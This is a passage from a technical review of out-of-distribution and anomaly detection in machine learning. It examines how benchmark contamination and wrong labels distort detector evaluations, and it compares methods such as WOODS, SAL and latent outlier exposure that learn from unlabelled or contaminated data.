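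Test data that contain the same difference can hide a detector's reliance on a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues exclude two resized image collections from their benchmark because obvious artifacts make them trivial to detect. *COOkeD* notes that far outliers are easier to detect because they usually differ from ID images in appearance as well as class. A good score on far outliers is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises new classes.

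*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) removes this clue by dividing the classes of each ImageNet variant into ID and OOD groups. Both groups then appear under the same changed conditions, so a detector cannot separate them by style alone. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) also studies batches in which conditions have changed for both ID and OOD inputs.

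Changing the training data can also remove the clue. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a network trained on outliers from a separate dataset may focus on low-level differences between the datasets rather than on content. They train on an unlabelled collection that contains both known and unknown classes, so an image's origin no longer marks it as OOD. A carmaker could achieve much the same by photographing foreign signs with its own cameras and adding German signs from other cameras to its ID data.

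## Experiments and data audits on wrong labels

A detector can fail on new outliers and rare classes even when every training label is correct, and wrong labels cause further errors. In theory, random labelling errors leave the ranking of inputs intact if they are not too frequent, while labelling errors concentrated in certain kinds of input can distort it.

### Random flips between ID and OOD

In *ADBench*, Han and colleagues started with every anomaly labeled, then tested random errors by flipping up to half of all labels between normal and anomalous. With 5% of the labels wrong, AUROC fell by a median of 1.91% for supervised methods and 1.52% for semi-supervised ones, but the losses were large at high error rates.

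When anomalies are rare, a 5% error rate can make a large share of the anomaly labels wrong. In the ten datasets that the researchers made from images and texts, only 5% of the records were anomalies. A training set of 10,000 such records has 500 anomalies and 9,500 normal records. If 5% of the labels are flipped at random, 25 anomalies are labeled normal and 475 normal records are labeled anomalies, so half of the 950 records labeled as anomalies are actually normal. The median loss covers all 57 datasets, some of which have far more anomalies, but it suggests that detectors can tolerate a lot of random error.

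At the other extreme, when half of the labels are wrong at random, any method that relies on them can do no better than chance, so failure at that noise level isn't evidence of a weakness in a particular detector.

The direction of the errors also matters. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026), a benchmark of detectors that learn from incomplete or unreliable labels, deliberately mislabelled normal records as anomalies, anomalies as normal, and both at once. Marking normal records as anomalies did more damage than the reverse. According to the paper, false anomalies corrupt the pattern the detectors learn, whereas an anomaly marked as normal joins the unlabelled data, which these methods already assume contains some anomalies.

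Class imbalance probably explains part of the difference. In a dataset of 10,000 records with 500 anomalies, flipping the labels of 10% of the normal records adds 950 false anomalies to the 500 real ones. Flipping the labels of 10% of the anomalies leaves 450 labeled correctly and adds 50 to the 9,500 normal records, about 0.5% of that set.

Hidden anomalies still reduce detectors' performance. *AnoOnly* (2023) compared two semi-supervised detectors that treat unlabelled training data as normal, training each with and without the anomalies in that data. Leaving the anomalies in lowered FEAWAD's performance by 5.0% and DevNet's by 2.9%.

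The best detector on clean labels isn't necessarily the best on noisy ones. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* tested LimiX and TabPFN, two models for tabular data. LimiX did better on clean data but declined sharply at fairly low noise levels. TabPFN tolerated a wide range of errors and failed abruptly only when both kinds of label error were extreme. A developer who expects wrong labels should therefore compare detectors with some label errors added to the training set.

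### Errors that follow a pattern

Flipping labels at random leaves out the errors that theory predicts will do the most harm. Real labels often come from a process that gets the same kind of case wrong every time. The survey *Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives the example of network intrusions, where accurate labels are expensive, so developers may label their data with old security rules, such as one that flags unusual file movements.

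Suppose such a rule flags every nightly backup, and backups make up 200 of 10,000 training records. Only 2% of the labels are wrong, less than half the rate at which the detectors in *ADBench* lost so little. But every backup is mislabeled, so a detector that fits its training data will reject backups.

Fraud data have errors in the opposite direction. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) studies "hidden fraud", which is labeled as honest business in the training data because investigators have not discovered it. The chance that a fraud stays hidden depends on the company and on the companies connected to it. A detector trained on such labels may become good at finding frauds like those already discovered but rank better-hidden ones below honest companies, as can also happen when annotators miss subtle outliers.

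*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a controlled test of patterned label errors on PSM, a benchmark of server measurements. One kind of noise mislabeled scattered moments, and the other marked whole blocks of normal readings as anomalous, as might happen if someone mistook a maintenance period for a fault.

Supervised detectors were stable under the scattered errors, particularly STAND, a recurrent network that carries information from one moment to the next. The paper attributes this to smoothing over time, since a single wrong label conflicts with the correct ones around it. Smoothing is less likely to help with a long block of errors. If a two-hour maintenance period is entirely mislabelled, the neighbouring labels agree with the error, and a network that smooths over a few minutes has no correct labels nearby to offset it.

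### ID objects in ImageNet's outlier sets

Image collections contain systematic errors too. Outlier sets often consist of classes from a large collection, excluding those whose names match an ID class. *In or Out?* tested how well this works when the ID classes are ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It counts an image as OOD only if no object from an ID class is visible, even in the background. The researchers inspected 400 random images from each of the most commonly used outlier sets and ignored unclear cases, which were at most 6.7% of a sample.

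| Outlier set | Images that show an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With 400 images, the sampling error is at most about five percentage points either way, too small to explain these figures. Across eleven sets, only 2,715 of the 4,400 inspected images were clean enough to keep.

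Some of the errors affect entire classes. Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". The largest group in Species, fungi, mostly overlaps with ImageNet's "mushroom". In other cases the class is not in ImageNet but the image also contains an ImageNet object, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra among the striped textures. An earlier attempt to clean Textures removed four overlapping classes, but about 20% of the remaining images still showed ID objects.

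The figures depend on the strict rule that an image is in-distribution if an ImageNet class appears anywhere in it, even in the background. One picture shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. A developer who cares only about the main object would label this picture OOD, and the detector should then reject it. But a hayfield is in-distribution under any reasonable rule if the classifier has a hay class.

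Such errors distort the test results. If 59.5% of the "outliers" are really ID, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images will accept 0.595 × 0.95 ≈ 57% of the outlier set. Its measured FPR95 is therefore 57% and its measured AUROC is about 70%, although it never accepts a real outlier.

The errors can also make a worse detector look better. Suppose detector A accepts 95% of the hidden ID images and 10% of the real outliers. Detector B often misses background objects, so it accepts only 60% of the hidden ID images, but it accepts 30% of the real outliers. On Places, the measured FPR95 would be 61% for A and 48% for B. *In or Out?* found this effect in individual images. A vision transformer recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and accepted the image. A weaker network, ResNet-50, recognised nothing and rejected it, which the benchmark counted as correct.

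The researchers removed the contaminated images from four of the sets and measured FPR95 again for two detectors, both using the same vision transformer.

| Outlier set | Fall in FPR95, highest class probability | Fall in FPR95, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 25.6 points | 33.2 points |
| Places | 19.6 points | 26.3 points |

Cleaning widened the Mahalanobis detector's lead over the other detector by about seven points on each set, so the wrong labels had understated its advantage. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent mistakes were images that did contain ID objects.

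The researchers also built a new outlier set, NINCO, and inspected each of its 5,879 images, which span 64 classes. To help them remember the 1,000 ID classes, they displayed a vision transformer's five best guesses beside each image. They removed every image that was ambiguous or contained a visible ID object. They concluded that no automatic filter could replace manual inspection, because a filter that could recognise difficult outliers would already have solved the problem the test set poses.

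Some outliers were hard to detect even with clean labels. The Mahalanobis detector with a pretrained vision transformer had the lowest average FPR95 on NINCO, but it still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels.

The audit covers test sets, but the same collections could supply training outliers, and the detector would then be trained on their labeling errors. If a training set had equal numbers of hayfield images labeled OOD and similar hay images labeled ID, the ideal discriminator would give both an ID probability of 0.5. Checking for matching class names would not prevent this.

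### Classifiers trained on wrong class labels

Wrong class labels can also harm detectors that take their score from an ordinary classifier. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, measured this for 20 post-hoc detection methods, which compute a score from a finished classifier without retraining it.

The researchers used datasets with both clean and faulty labels. For CIFAR-10, three people had relabelled each image. Their majority vote gives 9% wrong labels, and choosing a wrong label wherever at least one of them gave one raises this to 40%. CIFAR-100 has similar human labels. Clothing1M's labels come from shopping websites, and 38% are wrong in the part used here. For each faulty set, the researchers made two artificial versions with the same error rate. One reproduced how often people confuse each pair of classes but picked the images to mislabel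 at random, and the other spread the errors evenly over all classes. Combining three network designs, 22 sets of labels, three random starts and two stopping points gave 396 classifiers.

They then tested each method on seven collections of outliers, including digits, satellite images and food. The median AUROC over all classifiers and methods dropped by more than 5% with only 9% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong. The next table shows the best AUROC that each of five methods reached with any CIFAR-10 classifier.

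| Score | Clean labels | 9% wrong, human | 40% wrong, human | 40% wrong, evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 91.34% | 85.19% | 82.48% | 80.09% |
| Energy | 91.31% | 84.87% | 83.04% | 77.40% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 93.63% | 90.07% | 86.30% | 84.14% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.07% | 87.93% | 86.74% | 89.20% |
| GRAM | 94.45% | 89.49% | 88.60% | 87.98% |

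GRAM compares correlations between features at several layers with those of the training data. It performed best overall. Methods based on distances between features generally performed better than those based on class probabilities. But GRAM's performance depended heavily on the network design. It worked well with ResNet18 but often did worse than chance with the other two networks.

Evenly spread errors usually did the most harm, though accuracy was about the same for all three kinds. The researchers suggest that when errors concentrate in particular classes or images, a classifier can learn to be unsure about those. When the errors could be anywhere, it becomes less confident about everything, and its ID images look more like outliers. For wrong ID/OOD labels, theory predicts the opposite, that uniform errors are the harmless kind. The two results are compatible because a score such as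 the highest class probability measures the classifier's confidence, which uniform errors reduce, rather than the odds that an image is ID.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also measured how well each method separates outliers from ID images that the classifier gets wrong. The method that scores images by their highest class probability had a median AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance, however accurate the classifier was. Only four methods reached a median of 60%, and none of the others exceeded 55%.

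Wrong labels do much of their damage by making the classifier less accurate. Overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for correctly and incorrectly classified images, weighted by the number of images in each group. If a score reaches 93% on the first group and 50% on the second, a classifier that is right 95% of the time gives an overall AUROC of 90.9%. If wrong labels reduce accuracy to 70%, the overall AUROC drops to 80.1%, even though the score works as well within each group as before.

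Like rejections of images taken under changed conditions, these rejections are mistakes only if the detector is meant to find new classes rather than withhold unreliable answers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ask whether a detector should ignore the classifier's errors on ID images.

The problem persisted with more familiar training data. The researchers fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on half of the classes in a bird dataset and an aircraft dataset, and used the other half as outliers. As they added more wrong labels, AUROC moved towards 50%.

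Accurate labels mattered less for computing the Mahalanobis method's class averages, a step that follows training. For CIFAR, averages from 50,000 training images, some with wrong labels, gave better detection than averages from 1,000 images with clean labels. The larger set's size evidently made up for the errors, but in both cases the network that produced the features had learned from the noisy labels.

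Hodge and colleagues cite the study by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues when they argue that supervised and semi-supervised detectors need accurate labels. The study supports that argument only indirectly, because its wrong labels were class labels on ID images, and no detector learned from wrong ID/OOD labels. Wrong class labels could not affect a discriminator trained only to separate ID from OOD images. They might affect outlier exposure, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues left methods that train with outliers to future work.

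The review also gets the study's advice wrong. Hodge and colleagues say the study recommends introducing uniform label noise into the training data, but the original paper encourages researchers to use such noise to evaluate how detectors perform in the worst case. That test does require training a classifier on noisy labels, which may explain the misreading. But a developer who added the noise to the training data of a system meant for use could expect worse detection, as the last column of the table shows.

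### Correcting the labels or the training

Most remedies for wrong class labels aim to restore the classifier's accuracy. One common approach estimates a transition matrix, which lists how often each true class receives each label. If half of the German 60 signs are labeled 80, the classifier can still assign a clear 60 sign a probability of 1 for class 60. The matrix converts this into a probability of one half for each label before training computes the loss, so the classifier can fit the data without lowering its confidence.

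Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, tested whether such methods also help with OOD detection. Their own method, NOODLE, adds a second step that works on the features. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, it finds the ten directions that best describe the features in each training batch, treats the rest of each feature vector as residue, and adds the length of the residue to the loss:

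loss = corrected class loss + λ × sum over examples of ‖*h*(*x*) − *QQ*ᵀ*h*(*x*)‖

Here *h*(*x*) is the feature vector and *Q* contains the ten directions. Clean classes form compact groups that a few directions can describe, and wrong labels scatter them, so the penalty should make the groups compact again. The table gives average FPR95 on six collections of outliers. All five methods score an image by its distance to the nearest training examples.

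| Training method | Clean labels | 50% wrong, evenly spread | 40% wrong, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (contrastive training) | 21.06% | 49.70% | 32.48% |
| Transition matrix | 18.32% | 31.35% | 36.28% |
| DivideMix | 40.81% | 38.82% | 39.32% |
| Co-teaching | 81.94% | 83.65% | 82.14% |
| NOODLE | 14.42% | 27.34% | 27.94% |

The transition matrix helped greatly with evenly spread errors but not with human errors, probably because it assumes the same error rate for every image in a class, whereas people mostly mislabel the confusing images. DivideMix and Co-teaching, which try to pick out the correctly labeled examples, both detected outliers much worse than uncorrected training when the labels were clean.

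The 12.5% reduction in FPR95 that the paper claims at the highest noise level is relative. The absolute difference from the best alternative was four percentage points, and on human labels it was about three. NOODLE also improved on the plain transition matrix by four points when the labels were clean, so part of its benefit is unrelated to label noise. The comparison favours NOODLE because Al Azad and Ibrahim report the best-performing variant of their method and some of the competing detectors seem to have trained badly. One of them, CIDER, accepted 98% of outliers even with clean labels, which is worse than random scores would do.

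In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) confirm that restoring accuracy doesn't necessarily restore detection. They trained classifiers with seven methods designed for noisy labels and used energy as the detection score. On CIFAR-100 with half of the labels wrong, six of the methods reached an accuracy between 74.6% and 79.3%, but their AUROC on near outliers ranged from 47.8% to 77.4%. The most accurate method, ProMix, had an AUROC of 63.9% on far outliers, compared with 76.1% for UNICON, whose accuracy was less than two points lower.

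For classifiers trained with DivideMix, switching from clean to noisy labels could reduce the number of misclassified ID images and still lower the AUROC between those images and outliers from about 71% to 50%. At 50%, the detection score no longer separates the two groups. However, on Food-101N, a set of food photographs with real label errors, the most accurate method was also the best at detection.

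As a remedy, Mao and colleagues create artificial outliers near class boundaries in feature space and train the network to give them higher energy than trusted ID examples. They added this to PSSCL, one of the seven methods, and measured AUROC on far outliers for CIFAR-10.

| Wrong labels in training | PSSCL | PSSCL with artificial outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, evenly spread | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| 50%, evenly spread | 92.3% | 95.9% |
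| 80%, evenly spread | 87.8% | 91.0% |
| 40%, between particular classes | 87.5% | 93.7% |

Accuracy also rose slightly in each case. Detection of near outliers improved less consistently. Most of the results come from single runs, so the smaller gains may be partly due to chance. The paper reports a larger gain of 13.6 points on human labels, but that figure needs checking. For five of the six methods in the relevant table, the AUROC is identical to the last digit for two different sets of human labels, which is an unlikely coincidence.

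*AnoOnly* handles wrong ID/OOD labels by removing the loss that treats all unlabelled data as normal, leaving only the loss on the labelled anomalies. The network's normalisation layers still capture the general statistics of the unlabelled data, which a few hidden anomalies hardly change. Detectors modified this way performed about as well when trained on contaminated data as when trained on clean data. The method cannot help if the labelled anomalies themselves are wrong, which *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* found more harmful than anomalies hidden in the unlabelled data.

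Developers can also look for wrong labels and remove or correct them. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that removing suspicious examples can help even if the search is imperfect, because wrong labels often do more harm than losing the data. It also recommends searching the validation and test sets, where errors lead to misleading conclusions.

Removing examples with suspect labels is riskier for an OOD detector than for an ordinary classifier. Methods that search for wrong labels often flag examples that are hard for a network to fit, including rare European signs with correct ID labels. Deleting these signs would leave a gap in the training set's ID coverage. Sending flagged images to a person for relabelling takes more work, but it keeps the rare signs in the training set.

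## Experiments with unlabelled outliers

According to Blanchard and colleagues' theory, a detector can learn from clean ID data and an unsorted mixture in which a share π of the inputs are outliers. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) train neural networks this way in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*. For a carmaker, the mixture would be the images its cars send back, which cost almost nothing to collect and probably include the kinds of outlier the cars encounter.

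Researchers usually build such streams artificially. Katz-Samuels and colleagues split CIFAR's 50,000 training images in half, kept one half as labelled ID data and mixed the other half with outliers from a different dataset. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, combined held-out plant photographs with ImageNet-O. The ID images in both streams closely match the labelled ones, as the theory requires. A real stream would also include images taken in new weather or with new cameras, so results on artificial streams are probably optimistic.

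### Treating the whole stream as OOD

The simplest approach is to label every image in the stream OOD and train as usual. For outlier exposure, this creates contradictory targets. Each training step in Katz-Samuels and colleagues' experiments used 128 labelled ID images and 128 images from the stream. If 10% of the stream consists of outliers, about 115 of its 128 images are ID. The network is then trained to predict the correct class for 128 ID images and to spread its predictions evenly across the classes for 115 others like them. With equal weights, the ideal classifier gives a clear ID image a top class probability of only 128/(128 + 115) ≈ 53%.

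Detection got much worse without full labels, although in theory the ranking should hold because outliers still get a much lower top probability. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and 300,000 varied web images as the outliers, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 44.29% on held-out web images when the stream contained only outliers, which is equivalent to having full labels. FPR95 rose to 72.18% when outliers made up 10% of the stream, and to 75.33% when they made up 5%. Having fewer outliers per step also contributed to the increase, since a step with 10% outliers includes about 13 of them instead of 128.

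The web images are a hard case because they are varied and come from the same source as CIFAR. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also built five streams that each contained 10% outliers from a single, more distinctive collection, and tested each detector on the collection in its stream. Treating the whole stream as OOD worked surprisingly well on these streams. The average FPR95 was 18.89%, compared with 79.94% for the plain classifier's highest class probability. It was 1.57% on house numbers but still 60.24% on scenes. However, the classifier's accuracy fell from 75.96% to 71.65%.

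### WOODS: limiting errors on the labelled data

WOODS, the method that SCONE modifies, replaces the contradictory targets with a constrained problem. Training minimises the share of the stream that the detector accepts as ID, subject to two limits:

- the detector may reject at most 5% of the labelled ID images;
- the classifier's loss may be at most twice what it was before this training.

This works because the first limit caps the share of ID images that the detector can reject, so it can reject much more of the stream only by rejecting outliers. Suppose that the limit is 5% and that outliers make up 10% of the stream. A detector at the limit accepts 95% of the ID images, which is 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% of the stream. If it misses half of the outliers, it accepts another 5%, for a total of 90.5%. Rejecting those outliers too would lower the total to 85.5%, the minimum that the limit allows.

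A network can't train on counts of accepted images, so WOODS replaces the count with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 as an image's energy passes zero. Penalties enforce the two limits. After each pass through the data, the algorithm raises the penalty on any limit the network has exceeded, by more if the excess is large. Outlier exposure uses a fixed weight λ instead, so it can sacrifice accuracy on ID data.

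The next table gives FPR95 on the web images, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. The last column shows how much of the gap WOODS closed between outlier exposure on the mixed stream and on pure outliers (44.29%).

| Outliers in the stream | Outlier exposure on the whole stream | WOODS | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.33% | 62.48% | 41% |
| 10% | 72.18% | 55.51% | 60% |
| 20% | 65.40% | 49.87% | 74% |
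| 50% | 53.70% | 45.00% | 92% |

WOODS therefore makes up for most of the missing labels when outliers are common, but less than half when they are rare. Katz-Samuels and colleagues' error bound, like Blanchard and colleagues', divides sampling error by π, so it also predicts that rare outliers are harder to learn from.

The experiments still used some labelled outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues set aside 30% of the outliers available for training and used them to choose the settings for WOODS and the methods compared with it. A carmaker would have to sort some images by hand to do the same.

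They also tried a variant, WOODS-alt, which replaces the energy score with a small separate network trained to detect outliers. On the five streams with distinctive outliers, it lowered average FPR95 from 11.53% to 7.80%. They don't expect it to do as well on unseen outliers, because the energy score can detect outliers to some extent without training on any, while a new network learns from scratch.

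### SAL: picking out the likely outliers first

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents SAL (Separate And Learn), which uses gradients to pick likely outliers from the stream and then trains a binary discriminator on them. Medix, by Abbas and colleagues, also uses gradients to select outliers.

A gradient lists how training would change each of the network's weights to fit an example better. SAL computes gradients for the weights of the network's second-to-last layer, as follows:

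1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data and compute the average gradient over those data.
2. For each image in the stream, take the class that the classifier predicts, treat it as correct and compute the gradient. Subtract the ID average.
3. Find the direction *v* in which these differences are largest overall.
4. Score each image by the squared length of its difference along *v*.
5. Pick the images that score above a threshold, which 95% of the labelled ID images fall below.

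In a network with only two weights, an ordinary sign might have a difference of (0.1, 0) and a foreign sign one of (3, 1). If *v* points along (3, 1), the ordinary sign scores 0.009 and the foreign sign scores 10. The foreign sign doesn't fit any class well, so the network would have to change a lot to fit it.

The discriminator then learns to separate the labelled ID images from the ones the filter picked. SAL leaves the rest of the stream out of this step, so an outlier that the filter misses doesn't enter the training set as ID. The carmaker, by contrast, treated every unmarked image as ID.

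Du and colleagues measured the filter's errors with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and textures as the outliers. The fourth column, calculated from the two columns before it, gives the share of picked images that were outliers.

| Outliers in the stream | Outliers missed | ID images wrongly picked | Outliers among the picked images | FPR95 of the final detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 52% | 5.77% |
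| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 68% | 5.73% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 81% | 5.71% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 94% | 5.64% |

The final detector did almost equally well in every row, even though nearly half of its training "outliers" in the first row were ID images. Theory predicts this if the wrongly picked images are a fairly random sample of the ID data, because such errors don't change the ranking.

Both steps are necessary. When Du and colleagues used the filter's score directly as a detector, average FPR95 on the five distinctive collections rose from the full method's 1.88% to 33.58%. When they kept the discriminator but selected its outliers with GradNorm, an older gradient score, average FPR95 was 23.84%, and most of that increase came from scenes and textures.

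Du and colleagues also prove a limit on the final detector's error. Without the less important constants, it is

error ≤ lowest possible error + *a* × δ + *b* × [(1 − π)/π] × *R* + sampling error

Here δ is an upper limit on the share of outliers that the filter would miss even with unlimited data. It is zero if the stream's gradients differ enough from the ID gradients. *R* is the lowest loss the classifier can reach on ID data, and it matters more when outliers are rare because the factor (1 − π)/π is 9 for a stream with 10% outliers and 99 for one with 1%. The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the loss and the threshold.

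When half the stream was textures, the measured difference between the gradients was 2.49, well above the 0.71 required by the theorem for δ to be zero. This check assumes that *R* is close to zero. The sampling error is a bigger problem, because it grows with √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of weights and *n* the number of labelled images. With a million weights and 25,000 images, √(*d*/*n*) is 6.3, so the theorem guarantees little for a network of realistic size, and the case for SAL rests on its experimental results.

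### Comparison with full labels

Du and colleagues used the same set-up as Katz-Samuels and colleagues, so one table can show both papers' results. The ID data are CIFAR-10, and the training outliers are the varied web images. The last column shows results for outlier exposure trained on pure outliers, which is the fully labelled case. All figures are FPR95.

| Test outliers | Outlier exposure, 10% stream | WOODS, 10% stream | SAL, 10% stream | Outlier exposure, full labels |
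|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images, held out | 30.69% | 19.82% | 10.20% | 10.43% |
| Scenes | 30.54% | 19.14% | 14.76% | 12.43% |
| Textures | 25.69% | 17.92% | 11.60% | 6.70% |
| House numbers | 13.18% | 5.70% | 4.94% | 1.72% |

On outliers of the same kind as those in the stream, SAL did as well without labels as outlier exposure did with them. It still did worse than outlier exposure on the other three collections. The comparison is imperfect because SAL trains a discriminator, which might have beaten outlier exposure if it had also been given pure outliers.

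Like other discriminators, SAL does worse when the test outliers differ from those in the unlabelled stream. FPR95 was 43.11% when the stream contained cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and the test outliers were resized pictures from the same set. With the two swapped, it was 19.30%. The pictures had similar content in both tests, so the way they were prepared evidently mattered.

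Even when the stream contained near outliers, they were harder to detect than distinctive ones. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 10% CIFAR-100 images in the stream, SAL accepted 24.51% of CIFAR-100 test images as ID and WOODS accepted 38.92%.

### Training sets with no clean part

WOODS and SAL need a clean set of ID data, but a bank looking for fraud may have only one set of transactions, with undiscovered frauds among them. In *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) estimate the missing labels while training the detector.

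The developer first states what share α of the training data is anomalous. The method then uses two losses, one that is low for normal examples and one that is low for anomalies. For Deep SVDD, the normal loss is the squared distance *d*² from its fixed point and the anomaly loss is 1/*d*². Training alternates between two steps:

1. Subtract each example's anomaly loss from its normal loss, and label the share α with the highest results as anomalies.
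2. Adjust the network with these labels, using the anomaly loss for the supposed anomalies and the normal loss for the rest.

An example with *d*² = 0.5 scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and one with *d*² = 4 scores 4 − 0.25 = 3.75. The second is more likely to be an anomaly, so training pushes it further from the point. A "soft" version of the method applies both losses at half weight to each suspected anomaly, in case it is normal. After training, the detector scores inputs by the normal loss alone, because new anomalies may differ from those in training.

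Qiu and colleagues tested the method mainly with NTL, a detector that learns from altered copies of its training data. They compared the method with two alternatives, ignoring the contamination and removing suspected anomalies before further training. The table gives AUROC.

| Data and share of anomalies | Contamination ignored | Suspects removed | Latent outlier exposure | Soft version | Clean training data |
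|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 91.3% | 93.5% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 92.9% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| Factory defects, 20% | 89.4% | 93.2% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 97.4% |
| Surveillance video, 20% | 76.0% | 74.9% | 59.6% | 79.2% | not given |

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the method recovered about four fifths of the performance lost to contamination. However, Qiu and colleagues found that a detector given the true labels did better than any method without them, because it could learn from the known anomalies as well as from clean data.

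The video result shows how the method can fail. If it labels a normal frame as an anomaly, the next step pushes that frame away from the normal data, which makes it look more anomalous. The soft version is less prone to this because it never treats a label as certain. On the video, it had the highest AUROC of the four methods at every contamination level tested, up to about 30%.

The developer also has to choose α, which the data cannot determine without further assumptions. On CIFAR-10, an error of five percentage points in α lowered AUROC by no more than 1.4 points. The tests on factory defects and on 30 tabular datasets may also overstate the method's performance, because Qiu and colleagues contaminated those training sets with noisy copies of anomalies from the test sets. The hidden anomalies were therefore of the same kinds as those the detector was tested on.

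### Outlier pools that contain ID classes

Like a stream, a pool of auxiliary outliers collected from the web will include some ID images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar mixture in a common benchmark that uses CIFAR-10 as ID and Tiny ImageNet as OOD. About 15% of the Tiny ImageNet test images belong to CIFAR-10's classes. They include six breeds of dog, such as golden retrievers, which the benchmark counts as OOD even though it counts CIFAR-10's dogs as ID.

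Yang and colleagues moved these images to the ID set and tested three existing detectors again. FPR95 rose from 0.46% to 55.0% for ODIN, from 1.56% to 50.6% for the energy score, and from 0.01% to 68.6% for MCD, which trains two classifiers to give different predictions on outliers. MCD is the only one of the three that learns from extra outliers, and it went from the lowest FPR95 to the highest.

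A detector that recognised only which collection a picture came from would get a similar result. With 10,000 test images from each collection, the new ID set has 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and about 1,500 from Tiny ImageNet. To accept 95% of these 11,500 images, the detector has to accept at least 925 of the 1,500, or 62%. It can't tell these images from the Tiny ImageNet outliers, so it would accept about 62% of the outliers too. The near-perfect scores on the old benchmark are therefore weak evidence that the detectors recognised unfamiliar objects.

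Yang and colleagues train on a mixed pool by first clustering the labelled and unlabelled images into groups with similar features. If labelled images of one class make up a large enough share of a group, the unlabelled images in that group join the class. With a cutoff of 80%, for example, 15 unlabelled images grouped with 85 labelled dogs would all join the dog class. The remaining unlabelled images serve as training outliers, for which the model learns to predict a uniform distribution over the classes, as in outlier exposure. The method repeats the clustering before each pass through the data, so it can correct earlier mistakes.

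Peng and colleagues object that treating all leftover images as outliers puts many ID images among them. Their method, predictive sample assignment, uses two energy thresholds instead of one. With thresholds of −15 and −5, an image with an energy of −20 would join the ID set, one with −3 would join the outliers, and one with −10 would stay out of training. This makes both sets purer, but the discarded images probably include many near outliers and unusual ID images, which a detector most needs to learn from.

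### ID data without class labels

A developer may know that images are ID but not which class each belongs to. A binary discriminator doesn't need class labels, but they can still improve the features it uses. The training loss in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) has one term that pulls together the features of different images from the same class, and another that pulls together the features of altered copies of a single image. Without class labels, only the second term remains, so the loss doesn't directly pull together the features of photographs of two different stop signs.

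Fort and colleagues compared pretrained networks and found that AUROC was about four points lower when labels were missing. This gives a rough idea of the effect of missing ID labels, although the labels missing in their comparison were those of the pretraining images.

SAL depends more heavily on class labels because its filter starts from the classifier's predictions. When Du and colleagues replaced the predicted classes in the stream with random ones, average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.88% to 57.39%. The filter also works better when classes are easier to predict. With textures as the outliers, it missed 17% of them for CIFAR-10 and 30% for CIFAR-100, whose classes are harder to predict. A carmaker that wants to use SAL on its unsorted images should therefore label the classes of its ID signs first.

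### Asking people to label part of the stream

People can also check a small part of the stream. In Görnitz and colleagues' experiment with disguised web attacks, choosing the most informative connections to label reduced the number of labels needed from about 150 to 30.

Based on SAL's filter errors, the filter would pick about 610 images from a stream of 10,000 with 5% outliers, and 315 of those picked would be outliers. In Wheat and colleagues' factory simulation, labels became worthwhile at roughly 40 outliers. To find that many in the image stream, a person would have to check about 800 random images but only about 80 of the ones the filter picked.

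Checking the picked images may not improve SAL much, since its FPR95 on textures hardly depended on how many of those images were real outliers. The checked outliers would be more useful for choosing settings and measuring performance, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues did with images they already knew were outliers.

However, a person who checks only the images the filter picks will never see the other 185 outliers. These have gradients similar to those of ID images, so many are probably near outliers. A test set built from the picked images would make the detector look better than it is. The missed outliers make up about 2% of the images the filter did not pick, so checking 500 of those at random would find about ten.

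## Applied detectors and the demands of safety assurance

Developers of applied detectors take training outliers from whatever sources their field has. A plant-disease classifier can be trained with photographs of other things from a public collection, a medical classifier with rare conditions that clinics have already diagnosed, and a wildlife classifier with animals that a species database records as living outside a given country. Studies have used all three kinds of source, and they differ in how closely their test outliers resemble the training outliers.

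### Apple leaves and unrelated photographs

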